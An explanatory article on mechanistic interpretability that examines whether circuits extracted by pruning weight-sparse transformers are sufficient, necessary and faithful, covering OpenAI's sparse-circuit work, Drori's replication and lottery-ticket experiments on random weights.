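# Testing whether pruned circuits in sparse neural networks are faithful, necessary and sufficient

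## What a pruned circuit is and what is claimed for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior. Much of this research concerns *circuits*, small parts of a network that each carry out one task, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Researchers usually find a circuit by switching off as many units of a trained network as they can while the network still performs the task. They then present the remaining units as the explanation. But a set of units can give the right answers without being the mechanism that the whole network uses, so researchers also test their circuits, and they disagree about how much the tests prove.

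The disagreement is sharpest over *weight-sparse* networks. A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, and in a weight-sparse network most of them are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small weight-sparse language models on Python code. They extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code.

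### Nodes and edges

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, holds a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. This list is the *residual stream*, and each entry in it is a *channel*. The transformer's blocks run in sequence, each computing a result from the stream's current values and adding it back to the stream.

Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process one token at a time. Each neuron in them computes a weighted sum of channels, applies a nonlinear function and adds some multiple of the result to other channels. Attention blocks carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, an attention head computes three short lists of numbers called the query, key and value. The better a later token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies to the later token.

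Gao and colleagues define a *node* as one MLP neuron, one attention channel (a single entry of a query, key or value), one read from the residual stream, or one write to it. In a read, one block takes in a single residual channel, and in a write, one block adds to a single residual channel, so the same channel yields separate nodes at different blocks. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

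A circuit is a subset of the network's nodes, together with the edges between them, that is claimed to carry out a task. The *mask* defines the circuit by listing whether each node is kept or deleted. Gao and colleagues use one mask for all prompts and all token positions of a task, so they cannot tailor a circuit to a single sentence. Circuits for different tasks may overlap, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many of them.

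The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron has a positive activation on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. This carries the type of the opening mark to the last token, where the model predicts the matching closing mark. The circuit is appealing because a reader can check all of it by hand.

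### Why one weight in a thousand should give small circuits

Each neuron in an ordinary, dense network connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes leaving each neuron only a few dozen connections. The difference compounds when someone traces a computation backwards. If every node has 1,000 inputs, there are up to a million paths two steps back; with ten inputs, there are up to a hundred. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the string-closing circuit have 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

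Their other reason is more speculative. Dense networks seem to spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, which researchers call superposition. Spreading a concept takes connections, so if connections are scarce, training should favor networks that keep each concept in few neurons.

As Gao and colleagues expected, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at equal pretraining loss (equal skill at predicting code in general). Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues measure circuit size in edges, which favors a network that has few edges to begin with. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the comparison but counted nodes instead. Its sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model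 on two of three tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models did. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, though it is less uniform than the 16-fold average suggests.

### Two senses of pruning

"Pruning" has an older meaning in machine learning. *Weight pruning* compresses a trained network by setting some of its weights to zero, and the resulting network must still perform every task. *Circuit pruning* searches for a small set of nodes that can still perform one task when all other nodes are switched off. It produces a mask and leaves the weights unchanged. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) adapts gradient-based compression methods to circuit discovery. It masks edges, whereas Gao and colleagues mask nodes.

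A network can be made weight-sparse during training or by pruning afterwards, and the choice affects what to expect of its circuits. Gao and colleagues do it during training, keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each update and reducing the number kept over roughly the first half of the run. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, instead pruned a trained dense vision transformer, a network that classifies images, and then extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits had about a third as many weights as the dense model's, and with 90% removed, about a ninth. But pruning did not leave fewer nodes to interpret. The dense model's circuits used 15% of its 74,160 nodes, and the pruned models' circuits used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

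This does not contradict the OpenAI result. Zhang's sparsest network classified images and still had 10% of its weights nonzero. We don't yet know whether the training method or the degree of sparsity explains the difference. Either way, setting most weights to zero does not by itself guarantee a small number of nodes.

### Ablation, and four properties of a circuit

Researchers switch a node off by *ablating* it, which means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. That value may be the node's average activation (*mean ablation*), zero (*zero ablation*), or the node's activation on some other input (*resample ablation*). Gao and colleagues use the average over the pretraining data. The choice can change which circuits pass. Ablated nodes stay in place and keep sending their constant values to other nodes, so, as Zhang stresses, a circuit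 always runs inside its model and never as a network of its own.

$M$ is the set of all nodes and $C$ is the circuit. $L(S)$ is the *task loss* when the nodes in $S$ compute as usual and all others are ablated. Task loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A loss of 0.15, the usual target of Gao and colleagues, corresponds to a probability of about 0.86. Guessing between two options gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

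A circuit is **sufficient** if it can do the task alone. The test is to ablate everything else and check that

$$L(C) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest loss that still counts as performing the task.

It is **necessary** if the network cannot do the task without it. Here the researcher ablates only the circuit, leaves the rest intact (Gao and colleagues call this *inverse pruning*) and checks that

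$$L(M \setminus C) \ge \varphi,$$

where $\varphi$, a number above $\tau$, is the loss that counts as failure. Necessity in this sense belongs to the circuit as a whole. It does not follow that every node in the circuit matters.

A circuit is **faithful** if it produces the behavior in the same way as the whole model. No single inequality on task loss can express this, because different computations can have the same loss. The replication mentioned above found pruned circuits that reached low loss in ways the full model does not. Natural tests are to compare activations inside the circuit with those of the same nodes in the intact model, or to try inputs not used in pruning. Many papers, including the one by Bhaskar and colleagues, call a circuit faithful if its outputs are close to the model's, which is a form of sufficiency in the terms used here.

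Finally, a circuit is **minimal** if no proper subset of it passes the same test, so whether it is minimal depends on the test. To check this, researchers delete nodes from the circuit, singly and in groups, and rerun the test. A stronger claim is that no smaller circuit anywhere in the network passes.

### Two nodes that do the same job

In a toy network for the string-closing task, $x = +1$ if the string opened with a double quotation mark and $x = -1$ if it opened with a single one. Both are equally common. Nodes A and B are duplicates, each with activation $x$. A third node, D, tracks indentation, which is irrelevant to the task. A fixed output stage adds A and B, clips the sum to between $-1$ and $+1$, and multiplies it by 3. The result is the log-odds of a double closing mark versus a single one.

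When A and B both run, their sum is $\pm 2$ and the cutoff reduces it to $\pm 1$. The right answer leads by 3, has probability $1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.95$, and the loss is 0.05. The average of $x$ is zero, so an ablated A contributes nothing, but B alone still gives $\pm 1$ and the loss stays at 0.05. Ablate both and the model is guessing, at 0.69. With $\tau = 0.15$ and $\varphi = 0.6$:

| Circuit | Loss with the circuit alone | Loss with the circuit removed | Sufficient | Necessary |
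|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.69 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.69 | 0.05 | no | no |

A alone is sufficient and, by the sufficiency test, minimal, but it is not necessary. The pair is necessary, but it is not a minimal sufficient circuit, because either node alone is sufficient. Suppose instead that the network is a chain, where B copies A and the output stage reads only B. Then B is necessary, because the loss is 0.69 without it, but it is not sufficient, because B has nothing to copy when A is ablated. So none of the three properties implies another.

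Removing either A or B alone does no damage, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit will return one or the other but never both, and two runs may return different ones. The resulting circuit will match the full model's output on every input but leave out half of what the model does. Inverse pruning would immediately reveal the omission.

Trained networks contain near-duplicates too. In the weight-sparse model that Gao and colleagues studied for counting nested brackets, attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249, and their activations are highly correlated. Setting the layer 3 write to zero raised pretraining loss by 0.004 nats per token (nats are the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), while replacing it with a linear function of the layer 2 write raised loss by 0.0007. They judged the layer 3 write redundant, dropped it from the circuit and rescaled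 the layer 2 write to compensate. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of four dense language models, reports the opposite case, necessity without sufficiency. Ablating the 20 top-ranked edges pushed a normalized performance score below 0.1 in every model, but the circuits that could do the task alone were often far larger.

### Where the criteria came from

The criteria predate weight-sparse transformers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a dense model, picks the name that ends a sentence. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit whose nodes are 26 whole attention heads. They measured performance $F$ as the average difference between the logits of the correct and wrong names, and they proposed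 three criteria.

Wang and colleagues called a circuit *faithful* if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The full model scored 3.56 and their circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. They called a circuit *complete* if it and the model still score similarly when the same nodes are removed from both, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. They motivated this criterion with a model containing two identical circuits joined by an OR, which is the duplicate-node problem. They called a circuit *minimal* if, for every node in it, removing some set of other circuit nodes makes that node matter. The pair A and B is minimal by this definition, since each matters once the other is gone. They defined minimality this way because they wanted explanations to include both duplicates.

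They also had evidence that a circuit can score well and still be incomplete. A cruder circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their own, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test, in which they searched for the most damaging subsets. The gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original score.

Setting $K = C$ in the completeness formula compares the model without the circuit to a model with everything ablated. This special case is the necessity test, and some later papers, including *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), use only this case but still call it completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tests both the circuit alone and the model without it, measuring the probability of the right word as a fraction of the intact model's.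 An 11-neuron circuit in their network (sparse in its activations, not its weights) kept 95% of that probability when it ran alone, and removing it left 20%. Whether 20% counts as failure depends on the threshold $\varphi$.

### The claim for weight-sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues claim that their circuits are "necessary and sufficient" for the model's behavior on the tasks. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats this claim, citing mean-ablation experiments as confirmation. The search almost guarantees sufficiency, because it looks for a circuit that reaches the target loss. The finding is that such small circuits can reach it. The search does not guarantee necessity, which fails for A in the toy network, but Gao and colleagues report that removing their circuits severely impairs performance. They plot the resulting loss but do not require it to meet a fixed $\varphi$.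 They claim less about minimality. Their algorithm often leaves in a few nodes that barely affect the loss, and they removed these by hand from the circuits they interpreted.

Faithfulness is the contested claim. The paper's main text presents mean ablation as verification that the circuits implement the model's underlying computations, but its appendix says they are "by no means maximally faithful" and fall short of stricter standards. A circuit can satisfy both inequalities even if it works differently once the rest of the network is frozen. Researchers disagree about how likely this is in practice and what further test would rule it out.

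## The case that mean ablation and a removal test are enough

Gao and colleagues (ICML 2026) rely mainly on two tests. One mean-ablates everything outside the circuit, and the other removes only the circuit (inverse pruning). They argue that mean ablation tends to make a circuit look worse than it is, so a circuit that passes anyway deserves some trust. They also argue that removing the circuit covers part of what the first test misses, though they don't call the two tests together proof. In addition, they used one circuit to predict mistakes by the unpruned model, which is probably their best evidence because it needs no ablation.

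### How the search works

The mask consists of a switch $m_i$ for every node. Each switch depends on one learned number $\theta_i$, which has to stay between $-1$ and $1$:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the Heaviside step function. A node that is switched off outputs its pretraining average $\bar{x}_i$:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i.$$

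Gao and colleagues then look for the switches that minimize

$$J = L(C) + \lambda k,$$

where $L(C)$ is the task loss of the circuit alone, $k$ is the number of nodes switched on, and $\lambda$ is the price of a node. They start with $\lambda$ at 0.0001 and tune it from there. At that price, 100 extra nodes cost as much as 0.01 nats of task loss.

Gradient descent can't adjust a step function directly, since the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The usual trick, which they adopt, is to keep the hard step when running the network but to use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve (a sigmoid, $s$) when computing gradients:

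$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} + \lambda\right) s'(\theta_i).$$

The sign of the bracket determines which way $\theta_i$ moves. If switching the node on lowers the loss at a rate greater than $\lambda$, $\theta_i$ rises. Otherwise it falls, and once it passes zero the search deletes the node. The initial settings put nearly every $\theta_i$ close to 0.1, so the search starts with the whole network and deletes nodes from there. Because $s'$ is positive for deleted nodes too, a node can come back if later deletions make it useful again.

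These gradients are only approximate, and training sometimes ends with far more or far fewer nodes than are needed to reach the target loss. So Gao and colleagues finish by using bisection to find the value of $k$ at which the loss just reaches the target, usually 0.15. They also refit the scale and offset of the output logits, though they are not sure this step is principled.

The outcome of pruning depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, the node penalty and the steepness of the sigmoid. CARBS, an automatic tuning program, therefore searches for good settings separately for each pairing of model and task. It proposes eight combinations of settings in each of 32 rounds, so one circuit takes 256 complete pruning runs, and one model takes more than 5,000 across all 20 tasks. The circuits are poor in the first rounds and far better by the end.

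Gao and colleagues compared learned masks with a baseline that ranked nodes by a gradient estimate of their effect on the task loss and kept the top ones. The learned masks needed far fewer edges at every target loss tested.

### Small circuits, and what happens without them

In one of the 20 tasks, the model has to continue a variable name with `.add` if the variable is a set or with `+=` if it is a string. In another, it has to continue a loop header with `in` if the loop began with `for` or with a colon if it began with `while`. For each model, Gao and colleagues report the geometric mean of the number of edges across all tasks.

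The 16-fold advantage over a dense model does not depend on the usual target of 0.15. The sparse model's circuits stayed roughly 16 times smaller as the target varied from about 0.5, which is not much better than guessing, down to a few thousandths. Allowing more edges could also make a circuit as accurate as desired. If a small circuit were only a crude approximation to a mechanism spread over the whole network, one might expect the advantage to shrink as the target got stricter.

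Widening a network while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it better at predicting code and made its circuits smaller. Making a network of fixed size sparser also made its circuits smaller, but worsened its predictions.

The circuits in the diagrams are much smaller than these averages. The circuit for closing a string has 9 edges, while the average circuit in the scaling experiments has hundreds or thousands. The researchers interpreted circuits for only three tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each.

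The second half of the argument is the removal test. Gao and colleagues report that removing a larger circuit does slightly more damage than removing a smaller one, though they give no figures in the text. This fits their reading well, because removing a larger circuit should do much more damage if the smallest circuits missed most of what the network relies on.

This result is meaningful evidence because the search's objective doesn't favor circuits whose removal makes the rest of the network fail. But Gao and colleagues don't report removing a random set of nodes of the same size for comparison. Removing most such sets would probably do little harm, since a circuit is a very small part of the network. Still, without the comparison we can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing this task's mechanism and how much comes from disturbing nodes that the network needs for every task.

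### Predicting the unpruned model's mistakes

If the string-closing circuit works as described, the last token's query should be the same on every input, so that only the keys determine where the head attends. Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant value over the entire pretraining distribution. Loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, less than a fifth of the 0.000147 rise in their zero-ablation comparison. They are "confident" that the circuit describes how the model closes strings on these prompts.

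The circuit for counting brackets led to better evidence. The task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. The mechanism has three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds these up. It is active at every opening bracket.
2. The query of that attention head is almost zero, so the head attends equally to all earlier tokens and outputs the *average* of the value channel. It writes this to residual channel 1249, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
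3. A head in layer 4 takes the depth as its query. The head also has an attention sink, a fixed competitor for its attention. If the depth is small, the sink wins and the head outputs almost nothing. If the depth is large enough, the head writes a signal that favors `]]`.

An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens so far are opening brackets, the depth signal is proportional to $b/n$. Suppose, for illustration, that the cutoff is 0.075 and the text has 20 tokens. A flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.05 and a nested one with two gives 0.10, so the model gets both right. If a five-token comment containing a stray opening bracket is added before the flat list, the signal becomes $2/25 = 0.08$, and the model should wrongly close the list with `]]`. If the nested list is instead lengthened until the text has 40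 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly choose `]`.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. A code comment with an unmatched bracket led the model to close a flat list twice. As nested lists grew to about 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 and the probability of the right answer both fell, until the model preferred the wrong answer. They ran the long-list test on the unpruned model, so the values that replaced the deleted nodes can't explain the result. If the search had found a mechanism that exists only in the pruned network, we would have had no reason to expect these particular failures.

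A later version of the paper adds that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to weight-sparse training. But this also means that a network with a different circuit can fail in the same way, since any mechanism that averages over the context would be diluted as the list grows. The long-list result is therefore stronger evidence that the model averages than that it does so through these particular nodes. The link to channel 1249 is a correlation, and almost anything that declines with list length would correlate with the falling probability. Holding the channel at its short-list value while the list grows would be a more direct test.

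The diagram of the bracket circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is also a simplification. It omits 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which Gao and colleagues argue do nothing essential. For the last MLP block, a linear replacement raised pretraining loss by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 for zero ablation, so the replacement accounts for most of the block's effect. Gao and colleagues are only "reasonably confident" in the three steps.

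For the third task, telling a set from a string, they "believe" that the model uses two attention heads in sequence. If the code begins with `current = set()`, one head copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token. When `current` appears again later, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies its type forward. They inferred this from inspecting the circuit and made no adversarial prediction from it, as they did for brackets. Their confidence falls as the tasks get harder, so a defense of the method that rests on the string circuit alone covers only the easiest case.

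### Whether the parts mean the same thing elsewhere

A node could look meaningful on the prompts of one task and do something unrelated on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues checked for this by looking at node activations over the whole pretraining distribution. The channel the string-closing head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero outside strings. They say they picked this example because it was so clean, and that only some of the nodes they found have one exact meaning across that distribution.

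To test the same idea causally, the researchers trained a new sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps (with a sparsifying step in one direction) that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. In the sparse model's string-closing circuit, one channel tracked the type of quotation mark. On a prompt with a double quotation mark, they moved this channel toward its single-quote value and carried the change over to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task, choosing between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect. These edits support the researchers' labels for the two channels but don't test whether the circuits around those channels are complete.

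*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, addresses a similar question about single weights without using pruned circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from the MLP layers, set each one to zero in the otherwise intact model, and recorded where the predictions changed most. They then had a language model use those passages to write candidate rules, each a short Python function that marks the positions where the weight should matter. For example, one weight in the OpenAI model received the rule "the current token is `import` or `from`".

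They scored a rule $f$ by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. If $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_f - \mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_\varnothing - \mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

A recovery of 1 means that the marked positions account for the weight's entire effect. They also computed recovery for the opposite rule, which restores the weight only at the unmarked positions. They required a recovery of at least 0.75 for the rule and at most 0.25 for its opposite. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a rule that marked every position would otherwise score perfectly. The `import` rule had a recovery of 1, and its opposite had a recovery of 0.

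According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have such a description. The exact share depends on how strictly one counts:

| Model | One sample of new text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

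The percentages cover only nonzero weights, so the many zeros in a sparse model don't inflate them. They vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same with every language model tested in the study.

This is good evidence that training with sparse weights gives individual weights clearer roles, and it does not depend on circuit pruning. It supports the circuits only indirectly, though. A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the rules concern the current token or its neighbors, and none tracked a state such as being inside an open string, which the string-closing circuit has to carry forward. On the strict count, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model still lack a description.

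### Why mean ablation might understate a circuit

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues answer three objections from the proposal for causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs. The first is that average values can put the network in a state that no real input produces. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that if it does, an abnormal state should harm performance much more often than it helps. A circuit that performs well with abnormal values from the nodes outside it would then perform at least as well with normal ones.

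The second objection is that mean ablation can change performance unpredictably. Defenders of mean ablation grant that it probably adds noise, but they expect the noise to make circuits look larger and worse on average. The third objection is that averaging removes variation the model might depend on. Suppose one node usually disrupts the task and another corrects for it. If both are frozen at their averages, the circuit passes, even though the real model has to deal with the disruption. Defenders say the removal test reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

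They also argue that the main alternative is too lenient in one respect. In *activation patching*, researchers prepare pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and replace a node's activation on one prompt with its value on the other. In the task of telling a set from a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching therefore leaves any node that carries the name unchanged, and the search can delete the whole mechanism for copying names without penalty. Mean ablation over the pretraining data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that mechanism. In their early experiments, good scores were much easier to get with patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

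Gao and colleagues concede that full confidence will ultimately need some form of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has on the pretraining data without changing the result. They found this requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which checks a single value. Causal scrubbing also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. To test a version of this, they allowed each node only two values, one for "on" and one for "off". The task loss often stayed low, but the results were noisy and some tasks failed. Some of those failures are harmless, since the depth node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, which two values can't represent. Making models sparser gave smaller circuits but generally made their nodes harder to reduce to two values, so improving one reasonable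 measure of interpretability tended to worsen another.

### Where the argument assumes an unoptimized mask

It's plausible that an abnormal state usually hurts a circuit that someone proposed before running the test. A researcher might read the weights, guess which 12 nodes close a string, and ablate everything else. If the circuit passes, it probably wasn't luck. But Gao and colleagues search for masks that optimize the test score, so they don't sample typical masks.

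Suppose that deleting any one of 100 nodes changes the task loss by a random amount, with an average of $+0.001$ nats and a standard deviation of 0.005, and that the effects add up. Deleting 50 nodes at random then raises the loss by 0.05 nats on average. But about 42 of the 100 deletions lower the loss, and a search that makes only those deletions lowers it by about 0.15 nats. So an optimized mask can still get a misleadingly good score when deletion "harms more often than it helps".

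Real effects don't add up this neatly, but a commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports seeing much the same thing when pruning other descriptions of language models. In a large enough network, one can choose nodes that all matter to the computation, but where the effects of ablating them cancel out so that the network still gives the right answer.

The reply about noise is weaker still. Noise that lowers scores on average still makes some scores too high, and picking the smallest passing circuit favors those. The 256 tuning runs add a second round of selection to the gradient search. So mean ablation is unlikely to overstate a circuit's performance when a single mask is chosen in advance, but this conclusion doesn't extend to a mask selected by a large search.

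A deleted node outputs the same value on every prompt, so it carries no information about which kind of quotation mark opened the string. That information has to pass through nodes that the circuit keeps. The search can change what those nodes do with the information by choosing the constants around them, but constants alone can't produce the right answers.

Other parts of the case don't need the assumption. The point about variable names also holds for an optimized mask, because it concerns which information each kind of ablation removes. The removal test and the bracket failures don't need the assumption either, because the mask wasn't trained on them. The 16-fold comparison depends on it partly. Sparse and dense models went through the same kind of search, so a test that is too easy to pass would shrink the circuits of both, and the ratio would hold if they shrank by about the same factor.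 *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* proposes changing the search so that it returns faithful circuits and checking whether the sparse models' circuits are still smaller.

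## The case that pruning can invent circuits

Jacob Drori made that proposal in February 2026, after a replication left him doubting the circuits. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship program, he reproduced most of the size comparison and found circuits that he could explain step by step. He then checked whether the unpruned model works the way those circuits do. In several cases it doesn't, and one circuit performs a task that no one would expect the model to do.

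### The replication

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short, simply written stories. One was dense and had 1.4 million weights. The other three were 8 to 32 times as wide, but only 0.5 to 1.3 million of their weights were nonzero, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500. He followed OpenAI's pruning method closely, including the automatic tuning of its settings. His main change was to use zero ablation, because it usually gave smaller circuits.

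His three tasks use ordinary English. In the pronoun task, the model continues a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the two-name task, the model continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", and the right pronoun matches the first name. This is a simpler version of the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2. In the question task, the model ends a short sentence with a period or a question mark.

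The sparse models' circuits were smaller on most tasks, and they also made sense. In one circuit for the two-name task, some value nodes respond to male names and others to female names, and the attention head attends most strongly to the start of the prompt. The first name therefore has the most influence on the head's output, which raises or lowers the score of "him". But this explanation is based on activations from the pruned model, so it describes how the circuit works when the rest of the model is turned off.

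### Where the circuits and the model differ

Drori pruned one model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation of a prompt like "when leo went to the woods," was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Stories don't continue this way, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the right word. Drori computed this loss over the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to rank "is" above every other word, including "he", and not just above "when". The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

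The likely explanation is that the circuit uses a signal already present in the model. The model has to carry the gender of the name to the last token to choose between "he" and "she". Some paths presumably also lead from that signal to the scores of "is" and "when", but stronger influences outweigh them in the intact model. A search that can delete those influences only has to find the paths. If so, the gender information is real, but pruning created the circuit's use of it.

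The circuit for the real pronoun task has a different problem. All its attention nodes belong to one head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name, as one would expect if the model looks up the character's gender. In the circuit, which has no query or key nodes, the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answer because its value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words, so averaging over the prompt gives mostly the name's gender.

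Averaging works as long as the prompt has one name. With two characters, a plain average would mix their genders, and the lookup that the circuit lacks would matter. Drori argues that the averaging mechanism was not available to the original model, and that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the model does. A milder reading is that pruning only omitted the lookup and did not invent a mechanism.

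Some nodes also change their meaning after pruning. The two-name task depends only on the gender of the first name. In one pruned circuit for this task, a node in layer 1 is positive if that name is female and negative if it is male, and it suppresses "him". In the intact model, the same node's activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be detecting that name's gender.

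Another node, in layer 0, is negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the intact one. This is odd but may be harmless. If the node stays near zero on the other gender's names in both models, pruning has only shifted its activation on names by a constant, and it still separates the same two groups. The node in layer 1 has no such harmless explanation.

Drori's last finding is about how the circuits behave on new prompts. For the two-name task, he pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules always give the right pronoun on such prompts: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree only when both names have the same gender. The intact model, here the one with 3,072 residual channels, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on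 same-gender prompts, so it must mainly use the first name.

Drori then pruned this model 100 times with different initial masks and data orders. Of the 100 circuits, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. (Drori shows a large spike at zero in a histogram but doesn't give a count.) A circuit that favored neither pronoun would score around 0.5, so a score near zero means that the circuit confidently follows the wrong rule.

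The intact model's small drop from 0.89 to 0.81 may mean that the model gives the second name a little weight. If so, the bad circuits isolate a real but minor influence that the rest of the model normally outweighs. Pruning wouldn't have entirely invented them, but they still misrepresent how the model does the task.

The runs' disagreement in behavior matters here because disagreement in structure alone can be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of common or rare tokens from five dense language models. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found with one set of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Its conclusion is that a search samples from many equivalent circuits. Drori's runs returned circuits that are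 not equivalent, probably because his pruning prompts fit two different rules, whereas copying rare and common tokens takes the same rule.

### Masks over random weights

Drori had reason to suspect that pruning can invent circuits, because researchers had already shown that a mask can make an image classifier work even when its weights are untrained.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze networks at their random initial weights and learned only which weights to keep. A network with random weights classifies about 10% of handwritten digits correctly, which is chance. The researchers also trained a copy of the network and made a simple mask that kept the weights that were large after training and had the same sign as before training. Applying this mask to the random weights raised accuracy to about 80%, and a learned mask raised it to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10,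 a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 24% with the simple mask and 65.4% with the learned one.

Accuracy improved further when all weights in a layer had the same size and kept only their random signs, and the surviving weights were scaled up to compensate for the deleted ones. The best masks then reached 98.0% on digits and 76.5% on photographs, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for the same networks with trained weights.

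Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes. They learned a score for each weight and kept the top 30%, using a gradient approximation from the same family as the one Gao and colleagues later used for nodes. The 20.6 million weights they kept from a large network with random weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a smaller, fully trained network with 21.8 million weights. The large network reaches 78.1% when trained.

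Their explanation is combinatorial. Suppose that a randomly chosen part of the network has a tiny probability $q$ of performing well, and that the network has $S$ such parts. If we treat the parts as independent, the probability that none of them performs well is

$$(1-q)^S.$$

A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ parts, so $S$ grows enormously as the network gets wider, and this probability falls toward zero. The search must still find one of the good parts, and gradient descent can do this.

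This differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, though a commenter on Drori's post asked whether they are the same. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who proposed the hypothesis, claimed that a random network contains small subnetworks that *train* well. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their initial values, and trained those again. Their subnetworks became good at the task during that second round of training. In the experiments on random weights, no weight in the final network ever changes, so all of the network's skill comes from the choice of which weights to delete. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a kind of training.

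Circuit pruning optimizes a mask for a task, so when a circuit performs well, some of that performance may come from the pruning rather than the model.

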